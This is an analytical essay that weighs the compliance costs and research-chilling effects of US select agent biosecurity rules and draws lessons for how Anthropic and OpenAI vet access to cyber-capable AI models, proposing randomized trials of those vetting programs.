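Some of these figures are hard to believe. The average registered laboratory has about 39 approved people, so an hour a year for training records leaves about a minute and a half per person. The figure for registration also conflicts with the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 1 Instructions* (2017), which give 4 to 31 hours for laboratories that apply to the CDC and 12 to 19.5 hours for those that apply to APHIS. APHIS had said earlier that the changes behind the 2012 rules would make the form take longer.

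The total has also fallen by more than the drop in the number of laboratories can account for. An earlier edition of CDC's *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review* estimated 8,408 hours from 2016 data. Using 2018 data, CDC estimated 4,467. CDC attributed the later drop to 3,504 to a fall in the number of respondents. But from 2017 to the 2024 estimate, the number of laboratories fell by only about 16%, while the hours fell by 58%.

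In September 2026 the CDC raised its estimate to 8,919 hours, partly to correct earlier underestimates, according to Learn Laws. That is about 39 hours per laboratory, or one working week a year. The estimate still covers only the collection of information. If each of a laboratory's 39 people spent one day a year in training, that alone would take 312 hours, eight times the CDC's estimate per laboratory.

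The CDC's list also leaves out hosting inspectors. If ten inspectors came to a large laboratory for two weeks and one employee accompanied each pair, the visit would take up 50 working days of staff time.

### Equipment and people

The best evidence on the other costs comes from *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018), which reports interviews with staff at universities, companies, and public health and veterinary laboratories about what the rules had cost them. The researchers interviewed a limited number of people and offer the results as illustrations, so the figures may not be typical.

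According to these interviews, maintaining security equipment costs about as much as buying and installing it, so a laboratory that budgets only for the initial expense will run short. Laboratories also had to pay for new experiments because of the 2017 rule on killing pathogens. The rule didn't explicitly require them to retest procedures they already used, but they needed in-house data in case inspectors asked for it.

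Background checks and suitability assessments for Tier 1 staff can cost more than $2,000 per person. A laboratory of average size would pay about $78,000 if everyone needed Tier 1 access. Many institutions rearranged their rooms so that fewer people needed that access. Public health and veterinary laboratories often couldn't, because their staff test for many different agents in shared open space. They would have had to enroll nearly everyone, and several gave up their Tier 1 status or their whole registration.

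Waiting for approval can cost far more than the check itself. New employees need a constant escort until they are approved, so they contribute little to the research. At a salary of $60,000, a six-month wait costs $30,000 in pay, or 15 times the $2,000 check. New staff can often spend the wait training in ordinary laboratories, which reduces the loss. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because checks on them take the longest.

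### Who pays

The burden of compliance depends on who pays for it. Contract research companies, which run experiments for other firms, add the cost to their fees, and the government pays most of it because it funds most drug development against select agents. Universities and veterinary laboratories mostly pay for their own security. Berger and colleagues found no federal grants for maintaining security at either, and very little money for it at public health laboratories.

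Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, surveyed select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005. About 40% said they had used research funding to pay for required security upgrades, according to Morse. He also cites a 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a think tank, in which researchers complained mainly about the time and money spent on security, the bureaucracy, and the tedium of inventorying samples.

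Morse doesn't give a sample size for either study or explain how respondents were chosen. If researchers with a grievance were more likely to answer, 40% is too high. Someone who bought a $200 lock also counts the same in that figure as someone who gave up a technician's salary. Sandia asked soon after the 2003 rules took effect, when laboratories were still buying equipment, so the share may have fallen since. By 2018, most institutions in the interviews were paying for Tier 1 staff assessments from central funds rather than researchers' grants.

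### What the rules add in maximum containment

Laboratories that handle viruses such as Ebola would be expensive even without the select agent rules. Shurtleff and colleagues describe how a new worker learns to use a sealed, air-fed suit, often after gaining experience at a lower safety level. Some institutions add a three-week course. The worker then enters the laboratory many times under a mentor's supervision before being allowed in alone. Any sensible laboratory would require most of this training even without the rules, because a torn glove could be fatal.

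The security rules also require clearances, access controls, inventories and inspections. Some institutions require the most thorough background investigation, for a Top Secret clearance, which covers finances, foreign travel and past residences as well as criminal history. Others require only the FBI's records check. Two scientists could therefore face very different waits before doing the same experiment. The difference comes from the requirements of the institution or its funder, so the select agent rules alone don't account for the longer wait.

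### Overlapping inspectors

Some of the burden came from several agencies checking the same laboratory. Shurtleff and colleagues report that in 2012 an Army laboratory could expect inspectors from the CDC, the Department of Agriculture, the Department of Transportation and the Army's own inspector general. The Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security had each added their own security programs.

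Executive Order 13546, the 2010 order that led to Tier 1, was also meant to reduce this duplication. In the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, President Obama warned that poor coordination between agencies might make compliance costly enough to discourage research. He gave the agencies six months to plan for accepting one another's inspections and using common procedures. Once the new rules were final, each department also had to review each year any stricter requirements of its own and revise or rescind them "as appropriate."

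That last phrase left departments free to keep their extra rules, and the Army still had its own reliability program at the end of 2012. Paperwork was easier to unify, and the CDC and APHIS now collect information through an identical system. The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 4* page tells registered laboratories to use a shared electronic portal, eFSAP, to report agents they identify. The CDC listed fax as a way to receive information in its 2020 notice, but not in 2024.

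With a shared portal, a laboratory doesn't have to send the same information to two agencies, but inspectors can still disagree. In 2018, people at regulated institutions were still asking for more consistent inspections and faster answers, and they suggested increasing the program's funding to provide them.

### Which costs bought security

Inventories are the clearest case of a requirement that produces more records than security. According to Jonsson and colleagues, who run university containment laboratories, a laboratory must record the identity, source and date of receipt of each agent in long-term storage, along with the number of vials and their volumes. It must also log who takes a vial out, why, and when it comes back. The Responsible Official or a deputy checks the physical stock every quarter.

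Suppose two people count 5,000 vials together at 30 seconds a vial. Each count takes 83 hours of staff time, so four counts a year take 333 hours. None of these counts would detect the theft of a single drop from a vial. If the drop held 1,000 bacteria that divided once an hour, the thief would have about a billion after 20 hours.

Counting makes more sense for toxins than for organisms. Ricin doesn't multiply, so a thief has to take the full amount they want, and weighing the stock would reveal the loss. The rules could reasonably require frequent checks of toxins and less frequent ones of organisms.

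When a scientist leaves, the laboratory has to document what happens to that person's stocks. This inventory rule is worth the effort for organisms too. A full count at each departure and another each year would catch most samples before anyone forgot them. In a year with one departure, the laboratory would do two counts instead of four quarterly ones, which would take half the time. It would take even less if only the departing scientist's vials needed counting.

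Electronic door records are also useful and take no effort to collect. Investigators used them to reconstruct Bruce Ivins's late nights in the laboratory. A supervisor who sees such entries can ask what the person was doing inside, which the records can't show.

Researchers seem to object to particular rules more than to regulation itself. Morse cites a survey in which 93.4% of investigators said the government should regulate select agents, and they rated the FBI's records check the most effective part of the rules. This suggests that people will more readily accept filling out one form every three years than a task that takes up part of every week, though their opinion isn't evidence that the check stops attackers.

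### A small firm and a bank

Joining one of the AI programs costs much less than registering to work with select agents, because the programs don't require anyone to count vials or build a containment laboratory. But much of the work is the same whether an organization has five testers or 50.

In this example, a five-person testing firm and a bank with a 50-person red team both apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. The firm has no accreditation, so it applies through the route for smaller firms, and it needs separate approval to work for clients. The bank already manages its laptops, checks its employees' backgrounds and has a security certificate. All the hours below are assumptions for the first year.

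| Task | Small firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence and applying | 12 | 30 |
| Setting up separate workspaces | 8 | 40 |
| Replacing API keys | 16 | 120 |
| Login, device and network controls | 60 | 20 |
| Background checks | 5 | 10 |
| Approval for client work | 10 | 0 |
| Legal and privacy review | 10 | 80 |
| Total hours | 121 | 300 |
| Hours per tester | 24 | 6 |

At $100 an hour, the firm spends $12,100, or $2,420 per tester, and the bank spends $30,000, or $600 per tester. Even if the bank's total doubled, the firm would still spend about twice as much per tester. The biggest difference is in the security controls, which the bank bought years ago for other reasons.

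A five-person firm may well be on Anthropic's Team plan, which allows only Defense Access, so it would first have to move to an Enterprise or developer account. In the developer console, it can't use its default workspace for cyber work, so it has to create a separate one and keep ordinary customer traffic out of it. The bank may have several accounts, but Anthropic treats each as a separate organization that needs its own application. If the bank gets Mythos through a cloud provider, access starts about five business days after approval.

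Replacing API keys means rewriting each program that uses one so that it requests a short-lived credential. The table's figures are based on an assumed four hours per program, with four programs at the firm and 30 at the bank. The firm would recover its 16 hours in less than six months, because replacing four keys by hand every week, at ten minutes each, would take 35 hours a year.

Certification could cost the firm more than everything else combined. The table assumes that two of its testers already hold the certificates Anthropic requires. If neither did, and each needed 200 hours of study and a $2,000 course and exam, the firm would spend another $44,000. The bank can avoid this cost because an in-house team may submit a conference talk or a redacted test report instead, and so can the firm if it has a recent CVE credit. Still, Anthropic requires certificates only from the applicants least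 able to pay for them. It could let a small firm substitute a practical test that a skilled tester could finish in a day.

### Applying to several companies

Suppose both organizations want models from three companies with similar requirements. They can reuse their security controls and background checks but must repeat the other tasks. The firm's total rises from 121 hours to 233, or 47 per tester. The bank's rises from 300 to 840, or 17 per tester. The relative gap narrows because most of the bank's work has to be repeated, but the firm would still lose more than a week of each tester's year.

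A shared credential that covered only identity and qualifications would save the firm at most 24 of its 233 hours, the time it spends on two further rounds of evidence. The companies could save it 64 hours by also agreeing on one set of terms and one form for client work. The CDC and APHIS set a precedent by adopting common forms, and the companies could follow it while still making their own decisions about each applicant.

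Sparing small firms the technical setup would help them even more. Small drug companies usually hire contract laboratories for select agent work because building their own would cost too much. Anthropic could similarly offer a ready-made testing environment with short-lived credentials and a list of approved addresses. Workspaces, keys and security controls account for 84 of the firm's 121 hours for a single application. If the environment removed three-quarters of those, the firm's total would fall to 58 hours, or about 12 per tester. Some clients would refuse to let a test run on another company's servers, so firms should remain free to build their own environments.

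## Finding out whether research was lost

Research chilling is a more serious worry than the burden of compliance, because a laboratory can bear that burden and still do all the research it planned. Chilling occurs when people abandon, avoid or delay legitimate work because of the rules, even though the rules allow it. It is hard to measure because experiments that nobody ran leave no record, so researchers have instead counted what scientists published before and after the rules changed.

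### Papers per million dollars

The fullest count is a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues, a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University. They collected the published research on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, and compared the years before 2002 with the years after. They left out papers that the rules wouldn't affect, such as review articles. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is a common cause of hospital infections but isn't a select agent.

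The team took funding figures from two databases of US research spending and divided the number of papers by the amount of funding. The costs per paper in the table below are calculated from the results reported in CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010).

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
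| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella* became more expensive too, although the select agent rules didn't apply to it. If the cost of an anthrax paper had risen only as fast as that of a *Klebsiella* paper, it would have reached about $90,000. The actual cost was about 3.7 times that. For an Ebola paper, the actual cost was about 1.5 times the figure calculated the same way.

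The anthrax figure is less precise than it looks. An average that rounds to 3 papers could be between 2.5 and 3.5, so the true multiple could be between 3.2 and 4.4 even if the other averages are exact.

### Why the rules can't explain all of it

Funding for research on these agents surged after the anthrax letters, but papers appear years after the grants that pay for them. Suppose a field gets $10 million a year and publishes 170 papers, or 17 per million dollars. If its funding jumps to $50 million, it will still publish about 170 papers a year, or 3.4 per million, until the new projects produce results. That drop is close to the one in the anthrax figures, and it happens without any change in the rules. The number of papers actually rose, so the delay can't explain the whole drop, but a surge of money would lower the ratio for several years under any rules. A comparison with *Klebsiella*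 can't correct for this, because the anthrax letters gave nobody a reason to spend more on *Klebsiella* research.

The kind of research may also have changed. Morse points out that the study didn't consider what kind of experiments the money paid for, or the rising cost of animals and working with them in high containment. Testing a vaccine in monkeys costs far more per paper than growing bacteria in a dish. He also notes that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. This objection is weaker, because that change should have raised the cost of *Klebsiella* papers too.

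American science as a whole was also producing less for its money. Scientific American's *Diminishing returns?* describes a report that found the number of papers fell while funding rose. A general decline would explain why *Klebsiella* research became more expensive, but not why the cost of anthrax research rose so much more.

The study counted research funding, so it missed any security upgrades that universities paid for from their own budgets. This omission biases the estimate in the opposite direction, so although 3.7 is probably too high, it is not a firm upper limit on the effect of the rules.

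The rules probably did raise costs, because researchers could describe how. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that some of them told Casman the paperwork made their work take twice as long, and that money for experiments was going to cameras, guards and walls. If staff time is most of the cost of a paper, doubling the time would nearly double the cost. That would more than explain the extra increase for Ebola, but only about half of the extra increase for anthrax. These are a few people's estimates, though, and researchers who dislike paperwork may exaggerate how long it takes.

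A better study would compare anthrax with a pathogen that received new biodefense money but was never on the list. If the cost per paper rose just as much for that pathogen, the surge in funding would be the likely cause of both increases.

### More papers and more people

By other measures, the field grew. Dias and colleagues found that after 2002, scientists published more papers a year on both agents, more organizations took part, and they worked together more. The team had expected a few large institutions to dominate research on select agents, but they didn't.

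New scientists also began working with live anthrax and Ebola. Morse reports that Dias and colleagues found this influx even after controlling for funding, and found no similar influx into *Klebsiella* research. But many newcomers soon left. Morse suggests some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees, which happens in every science. Still, turnover didn't rise among *Klebsiella* researchers, so something about select agents may have put people off.

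The field might have grown even faster under lighter rules, so the rules may still have discouraged some research. But this evidence rules out the strongest complaint, that the rules would stop research on these agents.

The evidence on international work is mixed. Papers with both American and foreign authors became more common for Ebola and less common for anthrax. Grant writes that the laws probably discouraged work with foreign laboratories, but the decline in anthrax collaboration was in research that didn't involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, which is the work the select agent rules should affect least. Scientists may have avoided anything connected with anthrax to be safe. Export licenses could also be responsible, and Morse notes that the team didn't check whether they were a significant problem.

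In phone interviews, researchers told the team that the rules had made their partnerships slower and more tedious but hadn't ended them. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, gave Grant an example. A US soldier in Afghanistan had died of Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever, and a German institute had his body for further study. Her laboratory had spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus. She said other countries had adopted strict laws modeled on the American ones, which made foreign partners reluctant to share samples. Counting papers wouldn't reveal this kind of delay unless the work was never published.

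Hensley also said that getting into a maximum-containment laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months to get into even the lower-level laboratory where they trained. The Army adds its own requirements, so the select agent rules account for only part of the difference.

Delays like these can end a project. Berger and colleagues explain that a scientist can't carry over more than 25% of a grant's costs from one year to the next, so a laboratory that waits eight months for a new researcher may miss its promised goals. Several institutions also cut or ended their programs for visiting scientists, because most hosts require visitors to complete the host's clearance program even if they have already completed one at home. A visitor often brings a technique that the host laboratory lacks. Without the visitor, the laboratory has to learn the technique from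 scratch or drop the idea.

### Destroyed samples and lost scientists

When the rules took effect, some laboratories destroyed their samples. Casadevall and Relman suggested that many curators did this to avoid registering, but Morse says nobody has good data on how many collections were lost. The Federal Select Agent Program tried to transfer unwanted collections elsewhere. Some collections were already short of money, so they might have been lost anyway.

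The Scientist's *Select Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes John Galgiani, a University of Arizona researcher who studied valley fever, a lung disease that affects 50,000 people a year. He relied on other laboratories to send him strains of the fungus from patients. After the new rules arrived, those laboratories destroyed the samples because sending them had become too much trouble. The fungus was a select agent then but no longer is.

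Destroying samples is worse than most delays because nobody can recover a lost strain. The government could prevent much of this destruction at little cost by paying for shipping and giving laboratories six months to hand over their samples whenever it adds an agent to the list.

Some scientists left too. Morse writes that more than one prominent researcher publicly gave up select agent work rather than meet the new requirements. Their announcements are good evidence of their own motives but don't show how many others left quietly. The officials whom Berger and colleagues interviewed said researchers resented the Tier 1 suitability checks, but they hadn't seen anyone quit to avoid them.

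In a survey by the researcher Sutton, 93.4% of investigators supported regulating select agents, but according to Morse, many of the same people worried that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers. Someone can believe that the government should control anthrax and still switch to a safer organism after seeing a colleague prosecuted. The survey may also have missed the unhappiest scientists. If Sutton reached only those who still worked with select agents, the ones who had left because of the rules could not have answered.

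### Why laboratories left the program

Morse counted over 400 registered laboratories at the end of 2012. At the end of 2024 there were 230, a drop of at least 42%. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that the number has fallen in most years since 2015, with small increases in 2022 and 2024.

The timing of the withdrawals is a clue to their cause. From 2015 to 2024, 105 entities withdrew. Even if no new ones joined in that time, only about 335 could have been registered at the start of 2015. If Morse's count is comparable, at least 65 had left in the two years before that, just after the government introduced stricter rules for Tier 1 agents. But Morse counted "facilities," so the early drop could be smaller if some entities had more than one.

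Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern in their interviews. Many laboratories let their registrations lapse after the 2005 rules, and more left after the 2012 rules. The cost of security was a major reason for leaving, and it discouraged other laboratories from registering. One large university veterinary laboratory never registered, partly because it often hired the spouses of foreign students as technicians, and clearing the spouses would have taken too long.

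Other changes could have reduced the number without any loss of research:

- An agent may leave the list, as the valley fever fungus did, so that laboratories can keep working on it without registering.
- A drug company may close its own laboratory and pay a contract laboratory to run the same experiments.
- A laboratory may destroy old samples that nobody was using.
- Funding may run out, which ends research but isn't the fault of the rules.

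The number of people with access fell by 32%, a smaller drop than in the number of laboratories. The average laboratory therefore grew from at most 33 approved people to about 39. This suggests that small laboratories were more likely to leave, or that some work moved to larger ones. If the work moved, the country may have lost little research. But the loss of small public health laboratories could still hurt the response to an outbreak, which requires testing in many places at once.

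The program could ask each laboratory that leaves whether its select agent work has ended, moved elsewhere or no longer needs registration, and why. The reason laboratories gave in 2024, that they no longer needed select agents, could mean any of these. Asking would be especially useful now because, since *Brucella* left the list, many laboratories may have withdrawn while continuing all their experiments.

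### The French experience

France began registering laboratories that hold dangerous microbes and toxins in 2001, and in some ways its rules are stricter than the American ones. Laboratories must send the government an inventory of their samples every year, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in European Containment Level 3 Laboratories* (Pastorino, de Lamballerie and Charrel, 2017). A 2012 order also makes the laboratories restricted zones, so their directors must arrange monitoring of anyone who wants to join the research team and can face criminal penalties for breaking the rules.

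The French list also covers some genetic material and pieces of toxin that can't infect anyone. Pastorino and colleagues say no other country regulates such material this way. Regulating short fragments like this seems excessive, because a scientist who only wants a harmless piece of a microbe for a diagnostic test has to follow rules meant for the microbe itself.

Anthrax research at the Institut Pasteur in Paris goes back to Louis Pasteur's vaccine of 1881. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* (Goossens, 2024) describes a productive period there from 1986 to 2015. Goossens, who worked on anthrax at the institute, writes that governments added layer upon layer of regulation from the start of the 21st century, with a striking effect on anthrax research. He hopes the institute will resume the work when conditions improve.

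Goossens presents this as a personal account, and the history he recounts shows why the end of a research program doesn't prove that rules ended it. Anthrax research at the institute had stopped once before, from the early 1970s until 1986, for reasons unrelated to security rules. The institute was short of money in the 1960s, and to get more from the state, it had to separate its research from its commercial production. Its anthrax vaccines soon disappeared.

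He also worries about the institute's museum, which still has sealed vials of Pasteur's original vaccine strains. Nobody knows exactly what made those strains weak enough to use as vaccines, and sequencing their DNA might reveal it. Goossens warns that an institution could apply the rules so strictly that it makes an irreversible decision about such samples and later regrets it.

France and Germany offer a comparison that Dias and colleagues didn't have. According to Morse, Germany passed no new biosecurity law after 2001 and relied on its existing safety laws, some of which date from 1900. The two countries are similar in size and wealth, and both have strong microbiology. Researchers could compare papers per million euros in each, for the agents on the French list and for similar microbes that France doesn't list. If French output fell behind only for the listed agents, the French rules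 would be the most likely reason, as long as funding had changed similarly in both countries.

### What is known about blocked defenders

There is much less evidence on the AI programs. Most of it comes from individual cases, such as those of the two users who complained on OpenAI's forum after the company refused or removed their access.

These cases show that the programs sometimes block people who appear to be defenders, but not how often. People complain on forums when a company refuses them but rarely post when it approves them, so forums make refusals look more common than they are. On the other hand, someone who read the requirements and decided not to apply may never mention it.

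Independent researchers and small firms probably lose the most, especially in poorer countries. OpenAI limits which countries it supports, and fixed costs are also harder to bear where incomes are low. A tester who charges $100 an hour can pay for a $2,000 certificate with 20 hours of work, but one who charges $10 needs 200 hours. The lower-paid tester might look after software that American banks use, so excluding that tester could also hurt people who rely on the software.

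Anthropic and OpenAI could answer some of these questions with data they already have. They should publish how many people apply and how many are approved, are refused or give up partway, by country and by size of organization. If they approved 60% of applicants from Germany and 20% of those from Kenya, for example, they would have a reason to investigate the difference, though it wouldn't prove that the process was unfair.

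### Why counting vulnerabilities isn't enough

Counting the flaws that approved users find would repeat the main weakness of the anthrax study. Project Glasswing helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, but the models were improving quickly at the same time. The total could keep rising even if vetting kept out half of the people who could have used the models well, just as the number of anthrax papers rose while each one became more expensive.

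Berger and colleagues suggest measuring first the burden of complying with a rule, then the work people drop because of it, and finally what the country loses as a result. For a cyber program, that means measuring the time spent on applying and waiting, then the security work that didn't happen, and then the flaws that stayed open longer. For select agents, Berger and colleagues found little or no numerical data on the later steps, partly because nobody had planned to collect it. Anthropic and OpenAI can still plan to collect this data for their own programs.

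### A trial the companies could run

The fairest comparison is between defenders who have access and similar defenders still waiting for it. A company with a backlog could create the two groups by reviewing applications in random order, without lengthening the average wait. The early and late groups should then be alike in skill and honesty, so any large difference in their results would probably be due to access.

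In a hypothetical example, 1,000 organizations apply for permission to write exploits. The company reviews a random 500 first, and these get access about a month before the other 500. Organizations dealing with a live break-in skip the queue and don't count in the trial. Every applicant reports how many flaws it found in the month before the trial and in the month when only the early group had access.

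| Group | Flaws per team in the month before | Flaws per team in the trial month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed early | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Reviewed late | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Access added four flaws per team per month. Teams with access found six more than before, but the late group, which did not yet have access, also found two more, perhaps because the public models had improved. Without the late group, the company would attribute all six to access. If 300 legitimate teams a year each had to wait two months, they would find 2,400 fewer flaws during the wait.

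Both groups should include the applicants the company refuses. If it dropped them from the early group before reviewing the late group, the groups would no longer be comparable.

The trial would need to be large because a few teams would find dozens of flaws while many would find none. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much teams differ, was 12 flaws, then with 50 teams in each group, an estimated difference of four flaws would have a margin of error of about 4.7 either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 500 teams in each group, the margin would be about 1.5. Anthropic's highest tier is probably too small for a trial of its own, but Anthropic and OpenAI could combine their results for ordinary testing firms.

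Teams may also find the same flaws. If somebody else would have found half of the 2,400 in the same month, the public loses only 1,200. The evaluators should count each flaw once, whoever reports it. Where many teams study the same open-source software, randomizing by project would be better, so that everyone working on a project gets access at the same time.

Flaws found are only one of the things worth measuring.

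| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws reported | How much useful work access makes possible | Teams may report trivial flaws to raise their numbers |
| Flaws fixed within 90 days | Whether the public is safer | Depends on the software's owner as well as the tester |
| Time from application to decision | How long vetting delays work | Looks too short if it leaves out people who are still waiting |
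| Applications started but not finished | How many people the process puts off | Some people were never serious about applying |
| Blocked requests after approval | Work that the safeguards stop even for vetted users | Some of the requests deserved a block |

The number of flaws fixed is the most important of these, because a report that nobody acts on protects no one. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they could receive more reports than they can handle. If early access doubled the number of reports without increasing the number of fixes, the companies would do more good by paying for repairs than by speeding up their reviews.

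### People who never apply

Reviewing applications in random order can't measure the work of people who never apply, who may be the largest group. To reach them, the company could run a second trial with 2,000 open-source maintainers who seem eligible for defensive access but haven't applied. It would send all of them the standard invitation, and offer a random half a free security key and someone to help with the form.

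If 10% of the first group apply and pass, compared with 25% of the second, then the cost and trouble of applying kept out about 150 legitimate people in every 1,000, since both groups faced the same vetting standard. The company could then work out whether a free key, which might cost it $50, is worth providing. It should include enough maintainers from poorer countries to report their results separately.

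Refused applicants need another approach, because admitting a random sample of them could give an attacker a powerful tool. The company could instead ask them six months later whether they gave up the work, used another company's model or ran an open-weight model. Some would lie and many wouldn't answer. But if a large share of the apparently honest ones had moved to open-weight models, refusing them would have stopped little of their work and left the company unable to see it.

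University researchers should run these trials and be free to publish the results, since Anthropic and OpenAI each have a reason to find that their own vetting does little harm. The researchers wouldn't need to see anyone's prompts. Public vulnerability records would provide some of the data. Surveying 1,000 teams for 15 minutes a month would take 1,500 hours of their time over six months.

Each company should repeat the first trial about six months after releasing each important model. If teams on the waiting list now find as many flaws with open-weight models as the approved teams do, the company should review whether the restriction is still worth keeping.
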